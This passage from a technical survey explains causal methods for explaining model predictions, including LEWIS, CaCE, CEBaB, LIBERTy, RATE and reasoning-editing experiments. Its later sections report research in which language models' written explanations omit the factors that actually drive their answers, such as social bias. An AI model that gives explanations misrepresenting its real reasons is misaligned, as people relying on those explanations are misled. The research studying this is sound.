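Lin and colleagues note that the sampled attributes and factors need not come from the same graph, which is meant to remove the confounding. But it also pairs attributes with structures that may never occur together. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common kinds of molecule. In one, the central atom is a nitrogen with three neighbours, and the network outputs 0.9. In the other, it is a hydrogen with one neighbour, and the network outputs 0.1. If a latent factor controls the number of neighbours, its adjusted effect is

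(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × a) − (0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.4 + (a − b)/2

where a is the output for a hydrogen with three neighbours and b the output for a nitrogen with one. The dataset contains neither, so the network's training puts no constraint on a or b, and the effect could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. Molecules also differ in size, so one molecule's attributes may not even fit another's bonds.

Lin and colleagues tested OrphicX on a shift in the attributes. They divided each dataset into two clusters by node attributes, trained the explainer on the larger cluster and tested it on the other. For explanations with 70 per cent of the edges, accuracy was 67.1 per cent on Mutag, compared with 77.2 in the ordinary test, and 71.6 per cent on NCI1, another set of molecules, compared with 77.1. With 90 per cent of the edges, accuracy fell by less than two points on Mutag and rose by about two on NCI1.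 They conclude that OrphicX is robust to such shifts, but a drop of ten points is not small. They also did not run the same test without the adjustment, so the results don't show whether the adjustment made OrphicX more robust.

### Necessity and sufficiency of an applicant's attribute

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that uses past records to explain decisions such as loan approvals. The treatment in LEWIS is a real attribute of a person, including everything that follows from it, and the system can score an attribute that the algorithm never receives. The paper mentions an online pricing algorithm, investigated by the *Wall Street Journal*, that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. People who lived further away tended to have lower incomes, so income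 affected prices even though it was not an input.

LEWIS computes three scores for a higher value x of an attribute compared with a lower value x′:

- Necessity is the share of approved applicants with x who would have been refused with x′.
- Sufficiency is the share of refused applicants with x′ who would have been approved with x.
- The combined score is the share of all applicants who would be approved with x and refused with x′.

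Despite their names, the first two are not the deletion scores from earlier, which measure changes in a model's output. They are about people whose decisions are already known, so P(y | do(x)) is not enough to calculate them. Galhotra and colleagues need two assumptions. The recorded variables must satisfy the backdoor criterion, and the decisions must be monotone, meaning that raising the attribute never turns an approval into a refusal. Then, with C as the confounders,

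necessity = [Σ_c P(refused | c, x′) P(c | x) − P(refused | x)] / P(approved | x)

sufficiency = [Σ_c P(approved | c, x) P(c | x′) − P(approved | x′)] / P(refused | x′)

For example, take 1,000 invented loan applicants and suppose that having a steady job is the only confounder of savings and approval.

| Steady job | Savings | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | low | 400 | 40 |
| no | high | 100 | 20 |
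| yes | low | 100 | 60 |
| yes | high | 400 | 360 |

Of the 500 applicants with high savings, the lender approved 380. If their savings had been low, it would have approved 60 per cent of the 400 with jobs and 10 per cent of the 100 without, or 250 in total. The other 130 approvals depended on high savings, so the necessity score is 130/380, or 34 per cent. Of the 500 applicants with low savings, the lender refused 400. High savings would have raised approvals among these 500 from 100 to 170, so the sufficiency score is 70/400, or 17.5 per cent. Most of these applicants lack a steady job, and high savings only slightly raise the chance of approval for applicants without one.

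The combined score is 0.20, which equals the average effect under monotonicity. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) suggests interpreting the score as a measure of feature importance.

Monotonicity matters because the records show only net changes. If high savings led the lender to reject some applicants, more than 130 others must have benefited for the totals to stay the same. Without assuming monotonicity, Galhotra and colleagues' bounds put the necessity score between 34 and 66 per cent. Applying the bounds separately to people with and without jobs narrows the range to 34–47 per cent.

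LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores on artificial credit data for 10,000 people, where the true scores could be calculated. When the effect of age was made non-monotone, the errors stayed below 5 per cent as long as fewer than a quarter of the people approved at a lower age would have been refused at a higher one. Real data has no true scores, so the results there could only be compared with intuition and earlier studies.

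Omitting a confounder causes a larger error. Without a causal graph, LEWIS assumes no confounding and compares the raw approval rates. In the example these are 76 and 20 per cent, which would give a necessity score of 74 per cent and a sufficiency score of 70 per cent. A refused applicant would conclude that saving more would probably lead to approval, when the real chance is 17.5 per cent.

Adjusting for a mediator would also give wrong scores. In the artificial credit data, age affects the outcome only through savings and the status of the person's bank account, so adjusting for both would hide its effect. SHAP, which scores only the age field, gave age a score close to zero. To avoid adjusting for mediators, the formulas in LEWIS allow only context variables that the treatment does not affect. But Galhotra and colleagues define a local explanation as one that uses all of a single person's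 attributes as context, and these can include attributes that the treatment affects.

### When the text determines the treatment

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. Topic and writing level may affect both politeness and the reply, and nobody has a full list of such confounders. Researchers could adjust for the whole text to avoid missing any, but the text also determines whether the email is polite. Two emails with the same text can't differ in politeness, so overlap fails completely, whereas loan applicants with equal job status can still differ in their savings.

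The same happens less visibly with long lists of variables. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more variables makes hidden confounding less likely but makes the treatment easier to predict. Many estimators need strict overlap, which means that every case has a probability of treatment between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues prove in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) that if strict overlap holds, no classifier can predict the treatment from the adjustment variables with an accuracy above 1 − η.

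Analysts can put an upper bound on η by training a classifier to predict from the adjustment variables whether a review complains about the service. If the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, η is at most 0.01, and some comparisons would depend on very few reviews.

Gui and Veitch's solution is to discard the part of the text that only reveals the treatment. They divide a text into wording that depends on the treatment alone, wording that depends on other properties alone, and wording that depends on both. Adjusting for the last two parts blocks the backdoor paths, and without the first part the treatment is no longer certain. Nobody can mark these parts in a real email, so the method uses predictions of the outcome to separate them:

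1. Train a language model to predict two numbers from each text x: Q(1, x), the expected outcome if the text is polite, and Q(0, x), the expected outcome if it is rude.
2. Keep these two numbers and discard the text.
3. Estimate from the two numbers how likely the email is to be polite. Probabilities close to 1 are a warning that overlap still fails.
4. Combine the predicted outcomes with these probabilities, giving more weight to rude emails that resemble polite ones.

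The result is the average effect of politeness among the polite emails. Gui and Veitch compared it with a simpler estimate that averages Q(1, x) − Q(0, x). The simpler estimate was significantly biased, and its uncertainty intervals almost never contained the true effect. The full method was much less biased and its intervals contained the true effect much more often, partly because it tolerates larger errors in the language model's predictions.

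The method still needs overlap in the remaining wording. If every rude email is about an unpaid invoice, the topic alone reveals the treatment, and no summary can separate topic from rudeness. The method also measures only a direct effect. A diner who complains about the service may also describe the food more harshly, and adjusting for that harshness removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

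The two predictions are also harder to justify as a summary when the outcome is a model's output. They are adequate only if the wording specific to the treatment affects the outcome solely by making the reader perceive the treatment. "The waiter forgot us twice" and "service was a touch slow" both count as complaints about service, but a classifier may give them very different scores. An analyst who can run the classifier could rewrite the reviews instead.

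### Learning the causal graph from predictions

All these methods take the causal graph as given. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) try to learn part of it from data. Their treatments are human-annotated features, such as the shape of a bird's wing in a photograph. The model's input is only pixels, and an analyst needs only recorded predictions from it.

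Pixels fully determine the prediction, so nothing confounds the relationship between pixels and prediction. But an annotated feature can share a cause with something unannotated in the image. Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI, an algorithm that allows for unmeasured confounders. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables, then removes the edge between any two that test as independent among cases with equal values of other variables. The pattern of independences then determines some of the arrowheads on the remaining edges. The only background knowledge Sani and colleagues add is that a prediction cannot cause a feature of the image.

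| Edge between feature Z and prediction Ŷ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z causes the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | An unmeasured common cause links them, and Z does not cause the prediction |
| Z ○→ Ŷ | Z causes the prediction, or there is unmeasured confounding, or both |
| No edge | They are independent given some set of the measured features |

They demonstrated the method with 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. They trained a network on the pixels to 81 per cent accuracy, and then left circles out of the annotations. FCI correctly classified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's predictions, and linked rectangles to the predictions only through an unmeasured common cause.

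Horizontal bars make this inference possible because they make rectangles more likely. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be associated with it even among images with the same vertical bars, but they are not. This reasoning assumes faithfulness, meaning that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the causal graph rather than two effects that happen to cancel out.

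Sani and colleagues also studied a bird classifier, using 3,538 images and 26 annotated attributes. When they repeated the analysis on 50 resampled versions of the data, wing shape and wing pattern were identified most consistently as possible causes. They also studied a pneumonia classifier, using 239 chest X-rays and seven findings by radiologists. The likely causes were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung, all clinically relevant to pneumonia. They acknowledge that neither experiment has a known answer to check against.

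An auditor can use FCI to infer that a correlated feature is probably not a cause, but FCI doesn't measure how much a real cause affects the prediction. Measuring that effect would also require adjustment or an experiment with edited images.

### CXGNN's trained causal models

In *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, Behnam and Wang (2024) present CXGNN, which they claim is the first explainer for graph networks to measure cause and effect directly. It uses neural causal models, which replace each unknown mechanism in a causal graph with a small trainable network that has random inputs. Once trained, such a model can calculate the results of interventions, but only if the causal graph is right.

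CXGNN takes each node in turn, treats the node and its neighbourhood as a causal graph, and trains a neural causal model to predict the node's label. It then returns the neighbourhood whose central node has the highest "expressivity", Σ_y y P(y). For labels of 0 and 1, this is the predicted probability of label 1.

On six kinds of artificial graph, CXGNN recovered the exact explanation in 44 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 to 43 per cent for OrphicX. But in these graphs a node's label is 1 if it belongs to the true explanation and 0 if it doesn't. CXGNN trains on these labels and then looks for the node most likely to have a 1, so its training data contain the answer. It also never runs the graph network on an altered input. Even a perfect score would show only that CXGNN can find the pattern behind a label, which doesn't establish that the network relied on that pattern.

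The causal graph is also doubtful, because an edge in a molecule is a chemical bond, and a bond between two atoms is not evidence that one atom's label causes the other's.

Behnam and Wang report match rates of 67 and 75 per cent on two sets of real molecules, using a looser rule that accepts any part of the true explanation with at least 60 per cent of its size. Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For trees with a house attached, the paper reports that CXGNN's explanations match the true one exactly in 99.4 per cent of cases, but that on average only 61.67 per cent of their nodes belong to it. All the nodes in an exact match belong to the true explanation, so the average should be at least 99.4 per cent.

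### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Analysts often cannot rule out a hidden confounder, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. In the simplest case, the confounder is either present or absent and has the same effect on the outcome with and without the treatment. The bias is then

bias = γ × δ

where γ is how much the confounder raises the probability of the outcome, and δ is how much more common it is among treated cases.

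In the restaurant reviews, the effect of service complaints was 0.20 after adjusting for food complaints. Suppose the analyst had not recorded complaints about prices. These could account for the whole effect if, for example, a price complaint raised the probability of a negative verdict by 0.5 and, among reviews matched on food complaints, was 40 percentage points more common in those with a service complaint. If it raised the probability by 0.3 and were 20 points more common, it would account for 0.06, leaving an effect of 0.14.

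A recorded confounder provides a benchmark for how strong a hidden one would need to be. For food complaints, the product was 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a hidden confounder a little over half as strong could explain away the remaining effect. Judging whether one exists requires knowledge of how diners write reviews. For studies that match treated and untreated cases, *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends a tutorial by Rosenbaum on two software packages for sensitivity analysis.

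With no limit on the hidden confounder, the data constrain the effect much less. Half of the reviews complain about the service, and 78 per cent of those get a negative verdict, compared with 22 per cent of the rest. If all reviews complained, the rate could be anything from 39 to 89 per cent, depending on the verdicts the other half would then get. If none did, it could be anything from 11 to 61 per cent. The effect therefore lies between −0.22 and 0.78. For two yes-or-no variables, this range is always one unit wide and includes zero, so any narrower conclusion depends on an assumption about the confounding.

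Sensitivity analysis of this kind covers only hidden confounders, not mistakes such as adjusting for a mediator.

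## Editing a concept in the text

To measure how much a complaint about the service affects a classifier's prediction, an analyst can take one review, rewrite it without the complaint, run the classifier on both versions and subtract one output from the other. Neither version has to occur in a dataset, so this method avoids the overlap failure that affects comparisons of existing texts. The classifier's outputs are exact, so any error comes from the rewriting, which may change more than the complaint.

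### One text in two versions

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity for image classifiers. In their causal graph, concepts cause an image and the image causes the classifier's output. If C is a concept that is either present or absent, f the classifier and I the image, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

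For a single input x, the individual effect of changing the concept from c to c′ is

ICaCE = f(x with C changed to c′) − f(x)

and the causal concept effect is the average of such differences. Suppose an analyst writes each of three invented reviews with and without a complaint about the waiter:

| Rest of the review | P(negative), no complaint | P(negative), complaint | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
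| Soup was warm | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Soup was cold and the fish burnt | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Best meal of the year | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The average effect is 0.20, but the complaint changes the prediction eight times as much in the first review as in the second, where the comments about the food already determine the verdict. Someone asking about one prediction needs the individual effect.

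Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the measure on pictures of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explainer that finds a concept's direction in a network's internal representation, nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

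Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that someone can change one concept and leave every other concept alone, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Recolouring a bar is easy, but few concepts in photographs are that easy to change. For harder cases, they trained a generator to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that the generator can learn the same correlations as any other model and add cars when someone asks for a bicycle.

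### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to write versions in which one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two, and making the waiter friendly instead raises it to five.

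The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the four aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one. Two texts form a pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ in only one aspect. Paired texts can still differ in length or tone, which the labels don't cover, and many edits were large.

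Each pair gives both the difference in people's star ratings and the difference in a classifier's output. An explanation of the classifier has to match the second effect. The table shows the average of each effect for a change from negative to positive, with BERT, a language model, as the classifier.

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
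| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but the effect of service on BERT is almost 50% larger than its effect on people. An explainer that reported 0.98 stars for service would match the effect on diners but understate the effect on BERT.

The averages also depend on which reviews supply the pairs. In people's ratings, changing the food from negative to unmentioned adds 1.37 stars, and changing it from unmentioned to positive adds 1.02, for a total of 2.39. Changing it directly from negative to positive adds only 1.84. The two totals would match if all three averages came from the same reviews, so each average must cover a somewhat different set.

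Abraham and colleagues then had six explanation methods estimate the individual effects on the classifier without seeing the edited texts. They measured the distance between estimated and true effects by direction, by size and by both together. A simple baseline did best overall. To estimate the effect of better food on one review, it finds another diner's review with good food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods matched the best score on any of the three measures.

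The baseline is a form of matching and, like backdoor adjustment, removes confounding by the other three aspects. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the baseline was given both the change it had to estimate and predicted labels for every aspect, while several of the other methods were given neither.

One of those rivals, the earlier *CausaLM* (2020), avoids editing the text. Feder, Oved and colleagues thought generating counterfactual texts was too hard for the technology of the time, so they removed the concept from the model's internal representation instead. They fine-tune a language model with an adversarial task, which penalises it for keeping information about the concept, and with further tasks that preserve possible confounders. The effect is the difference between the output with the new representation and the output with the original one.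 This method can only estimate what happens when a concept disappears, so it cannot compare good service with bad. It also needs a new classifier trained on the new representation, which raises the same doubt as ROAR about whether the result describes the original model.

### Edits by language models, and matching

Human editors are slow and expensive. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead used a large language model to edit the text in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompt specifies the concept to change and the confounding concepts to keep. On CEBaB, these edits gave more accurate estimates than any matching method.

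Every explanation then requires a call to a large model, so Gat and colleagues also developed a substitute that needs less computation. They use the language model only during training, to learn a numerical representation in which two texts are close if one could serve as the counterfactual of the other. To explain a prediction, they look up the nearest existing text that has the desired value of the concept. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) instead trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the model being explained, on both original texts and approximate counterfactuals.

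Matching brings back the problems of observational data, including the need for overlap. Averaging over several matches reduces the noise from differences in wording, but it does not correct for a confounder that the similarity measure ignores.

### Whether related concepts should change too

An editor who changes a nurse in an interview transcript from a man to a woman must decide whether the nurse's department should change too. Keeping the department fixed measures the direct effect of gender on the model's output, while letting it change as it would in life measures the total effect. Confounders have to stay fixed in both cases, because changing the nurse's gender does not change the causes of gender.

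CEBaB's editors held everything else constant. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) chose the total effect instead, and wrote the causal model themselves so that they could compute it. Equations with random noise determine each concept's value from its causes. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text of about 300 words, using an invented persona and a template that give the texts some variety. The three datasets are interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence; medical forum posts, for predicting a disease; and personal statements, for predicting an applicant's quality.

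Producing a counterfactual takes three steps: keep the persona, the template and all the noise values of the original text, set the concept to its new value, and recompute everything downstream before GPT-4o writes the new text. In the interviews, for example, a nurse's department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

where 1 stands for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry and, in the gender variable, 1 for male. One of the published examples is an African American man (race = 0) in psychiatry. If his noise value was 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2. Had he been a woman, it would have given 1.2, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual nurse accordingly works in intensive care, and the measured effect of gender includes the effect of the move.

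The right effect to measure depends on the question. An auditor who suspects that a classifier reacts to gendered words should hold the department fixed. An auditor who wants to know how differently the classifier would treat women, given the jobs they would hold, needs the total effect. That requires a causal model of the world, as causal Shapley values do. Toker and colleagues don't claim that their equations are true. The equations don't need to be true for comparing explanation methods, because they define the effect that each method has to recover.

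The comparison covers several methods on five models. The error in the table is an average distance from the true individual effects. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises the probability of a class more.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
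| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This reverses the result on CEBaB. The edits ordered effects about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit much as people do, and people wrote its reference texts. In LIBERTy, the reference texts come from the equations. The editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, never saw these equations, but the matching methods could draw on 500 texts the equations produced.

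Part of the gap thus comes from a difference in access to data. Confusion between direct and total effects cannot explain all of it, because matching on predicted concepts is also meant to hold every other concept fixed, and it still beat the edits. The winner's margin may also depend on which models were explained, because its encoder and one of the five explained models are both versions of DeBERTa trained to predict the label. The winner's error was only 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o, barely better than the 0.52 for matching on predicted concepts.

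Toker and colleagues tested four prompts for editing a concept with Gemini. The prompt that fixes all other concepts did slightly better than the one that fixes confounders and lets mediators vary, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. However, they describe the latter as the best and used it in their main comparison. The results suggest that Gemini was bad at guessing how related concepts respond, so aiming for the direct effect may come closer to the total effect than guessing how the mediators change.

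Human annotators could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's texts, but only 84.7 per cent in the personal statements. Some interventions in these statements may therefore have changed a concept in the equations without visibly changing it in the text.

### Rewriting twice

A rewriter told to change one thing in a text usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever the instruction. They were studying reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during its training. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, rewriting a misspelled negative review as a correctly spelled positive one will make the effect of positive sentiment on the score look larger than it is.

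One remedy is to rewrite the text again, restoring its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling because both have been through the rewriter.

The algebra needs three ingredients. Let w be the attribute under study (1 or 0), z the features that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and q the features that it may alter, such as spelling. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts, a(w, z) + b(q). The true effect for a text is then τ = a(1, z) − a(0, z). Starting from a text with w = 1 and incidental features q₀, the rewards are

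original: a(1, z) + b(q₀)

first rewrite: a(0, z) + b(q₁)

second rewrite: a(1, z) + b(q₂)

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives

τ + b(q₀) − b(q₁)

which is wrong by the value of whatever the rewriter tidied up. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

τ + b(q₂) − b(q₁)

If q₁ and q₂ come from the same distribution, b(q₂) and b(q₁) have the same average, so their average difference approaches zero over many texts. For texts that start with w = 0, the estimate is the model's output on the first rewrite minus its output on the second. RATE averages the estimates for the two groups, weighting each group by its size.

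Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review originally scored −7.6, then −5.6 after a rewrite that made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

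The formula also shows how much confounding a single rewrite leaves. Suppose half of the reviews start with a vowel, and typos lower the score of each of these reviews by 2 points. The raw difference between the two groups is −2. Single rewrites give −2 for the vowel reviews and 0 for the others, an average of −1, so they remove only half of the confounding. In the experiment, the raw and single-rewrite estimates both moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A second test, of whether length affects a sentiment classifier, gave a similar result, except that the single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero.

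The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution in both directions. If rewriting towards positive sentiment also makes a text more polite and rewriting towards negative sentiment doesn't, the double-rewrite estimate of sentiment's effect will include the effect of politeness, and more data will not remove this error.

Side effects that accumulate with each rewrite are less harmful. Suppose each rewrite polishes the prose a little more and adds δ to the reward, so that polishing alone makes the twice-rewritten text score δ higher than the once-rewritten one. This raises the estimate by δ for texts that started with the attribute and lowers it by δ for the others. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the average over all texts, but the estimate for each group is still wrong.

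The second assumption is that the two parts of the reward add up. A reward model's score might depend on sentiment only in well-spelled reviews. The double rewrite would then give the effect of sentiment among well-spelled reviews. That effect could be large even if the original reviews had so many typos that their sentiment made no difference. Reber and colleagues present both assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all.

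Some attributes are also too vague to reverse. One response in Reber and colleagues' data, labelled as negative, calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The first rewrite calls it wonderful, and the second, which was supposed to restore the original sentiment, calls it disappointing. The rewards were 0.100 for the original, 0.102 for the first rewrite and 0.051 for the second. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with a double rewrite, because the double rewrite compares praise with a complaint that the original never made. Reber and colleagues found similar cases among neutral questions and recommend reading the rewrites.

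On published reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the raw differences did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. The typo experiment supports the method but can't confirm this conclusion, since nobody knows the true effect of length. The conclusion also depends on what "longer" means, because a rewriter told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else can only pad it, whereas the longer answers people write often have more content.

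### Comparing effects with stated reasons

A language model's explanation of its answer names some concepts in the question and omits others. Editing the question can show whether the named concepts are the ones that affect the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

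The method computes two numbers for every concept in a question. One is the causal effect, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers after and before an edit, averaged over the possible edits:

effect = Σ_y P(y | edited question) log [P(y | edited question) / P(y | original question)]

For the nursing question, the swap raised the probability of the first candidate from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The share of explanations that present the concept as a reason is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between the effect and this share across the concepts in the question.

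GPT-4o listed the concepts, wrote the edits and judged which concepts each explanation cited. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question, too few to estimate each effect precisely, so they fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and uses the data on each to improve the estimates of the others. They assumed that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size within a dataset, though possibly in different directions. A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations in the same way, because a question may contain only three concepts.

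They applied this to 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Brackets show 90 per cent credible intervals.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model had the highest score on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence. The individual cases are more informative. In one BBQ question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. One checks the oven, the other asks for help with measurements, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent.

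| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models almost always answered that the question could not be decided. When the edit removed the men's wealth, both frequently chose the man asking for help. Their explanations had cited the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training that makes models avoid judgements about social groups, and count it as a newly discovered kind of unfaithfulness. They also found a previously reported kind, in which explanations hide a social bias. This kind was more common in GPT-3.5, which had the best score, so it may have had the more harmful fault.

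The score can hide such faults, because a correlation over three concepts can be high even when one of them is badly wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although it almost never cited the men's wealth, which had the second-largest effect. Pooling in the hierarchical model also pulls scores towards the average for the dataset. The figures in the table give GPT-4o a correlation of −0.50, but its score after pooling is −0.34. Claude's three effects on this question were all 0.03, which left almost no variation to correlate, yet its score was 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

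Matton and colleagues don't correct for side effects of the edits, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a question reveals a man's wealth in two places, and the analyst treats these as separate concepts, removing either one may not change the model's answer because the model can still infer his wealth from the other. Both effects would look like zero, and an explanation that correctly cited his wealth would look unfaithful.

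The opposite error is possible in their medical example, about a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. In the question, the sentence that gives her mental status as "alert and oriented" also calls her anorexic. If the edit that removed her mental status also weakened the description of her as anorexic, part of the 0.32 is due to the eating disorder, which is what she needs treatment for.

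## Changing the model's written reasoning

Matton and colleagues found which concepts affected the answer by editing the questions, but not whether the reasoning written before the answer had its own effect. To test that, researchers change the reasoning while keeping the question the same.

### Direct and indirect effects

A language model writes its answer with both the question and its own reasoning in view. The causal graph has five arrows:

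question → reasoning → answer

question → answer

reasoning ← model's knowledge → answer

A single model's weights are constant, but they encode more knowledge of some subjects than others. On subjects where they encode a lot, the model tends to write good reasoning and would often answer correctly without it. Comparing good and bad reasoning across questions would therefore exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning from outside avoids this by removing both arrows that lead into it in the causal graph.

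In the earlier example, question q asks whether the 14:10 train, which takes 25 minutes, arrives in time for a 14:40 appointment. The model writes reasoning r and usually gives answer A, "yes". In a changed question q′, the train leaves at 14:20, and the reasoning r′ concludes that it arrives at 14:45. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
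| q | r | 0.9 |
| q | r′ | 0.5 |
| q′ | r′ | 0.3 |

The total effect of changing the question is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the reasoning. Swapping the reasoning while keeping the question gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The direct effect is the rest, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

That calculation holds the reasoning at r′. Researchers can also measure the direct effect with the original reasoning r, which requires a fourth probability. If the model answers "yes" to q′ with probability 0.8 when given r, this direct effect is −0.1. This and the indirect effect sum to −0.5, which falls short of the total effect because the question and the reasoning interact. Since a model writes different reasoning each time, each probability should be an average over many samples.

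In the middle row of the table, the model reads a question about the 14:10 train followed by reasoning about the 14:20, a combination it would rarely produce on its own. These experiments are hard to interpret because the model's answer may depend on how it handles the contradiction.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Lanham and others ran some of the first experiments that changed a model's written reasoning. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two of ten sentences as it does after all ten, it apparently didn't need the other eight.

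Lanham's group found that models varied widely in how much they used their reasoning, and that larger and more capable models seemed to use it less faithfully. Size now seems to be only part of the explanation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes later work in which reliance on reasoning depended on how much computation a problem required and whether the model had been trained to reason.

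In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) measured direct and indirect effects in twelve models. For the indirect effect, they kept the original question, such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", but gave the model the reasoning for a changed question about Neptune, and measured the fall in accuracy. For the direct effect, they changed the question and kept the original reasoning. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

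| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

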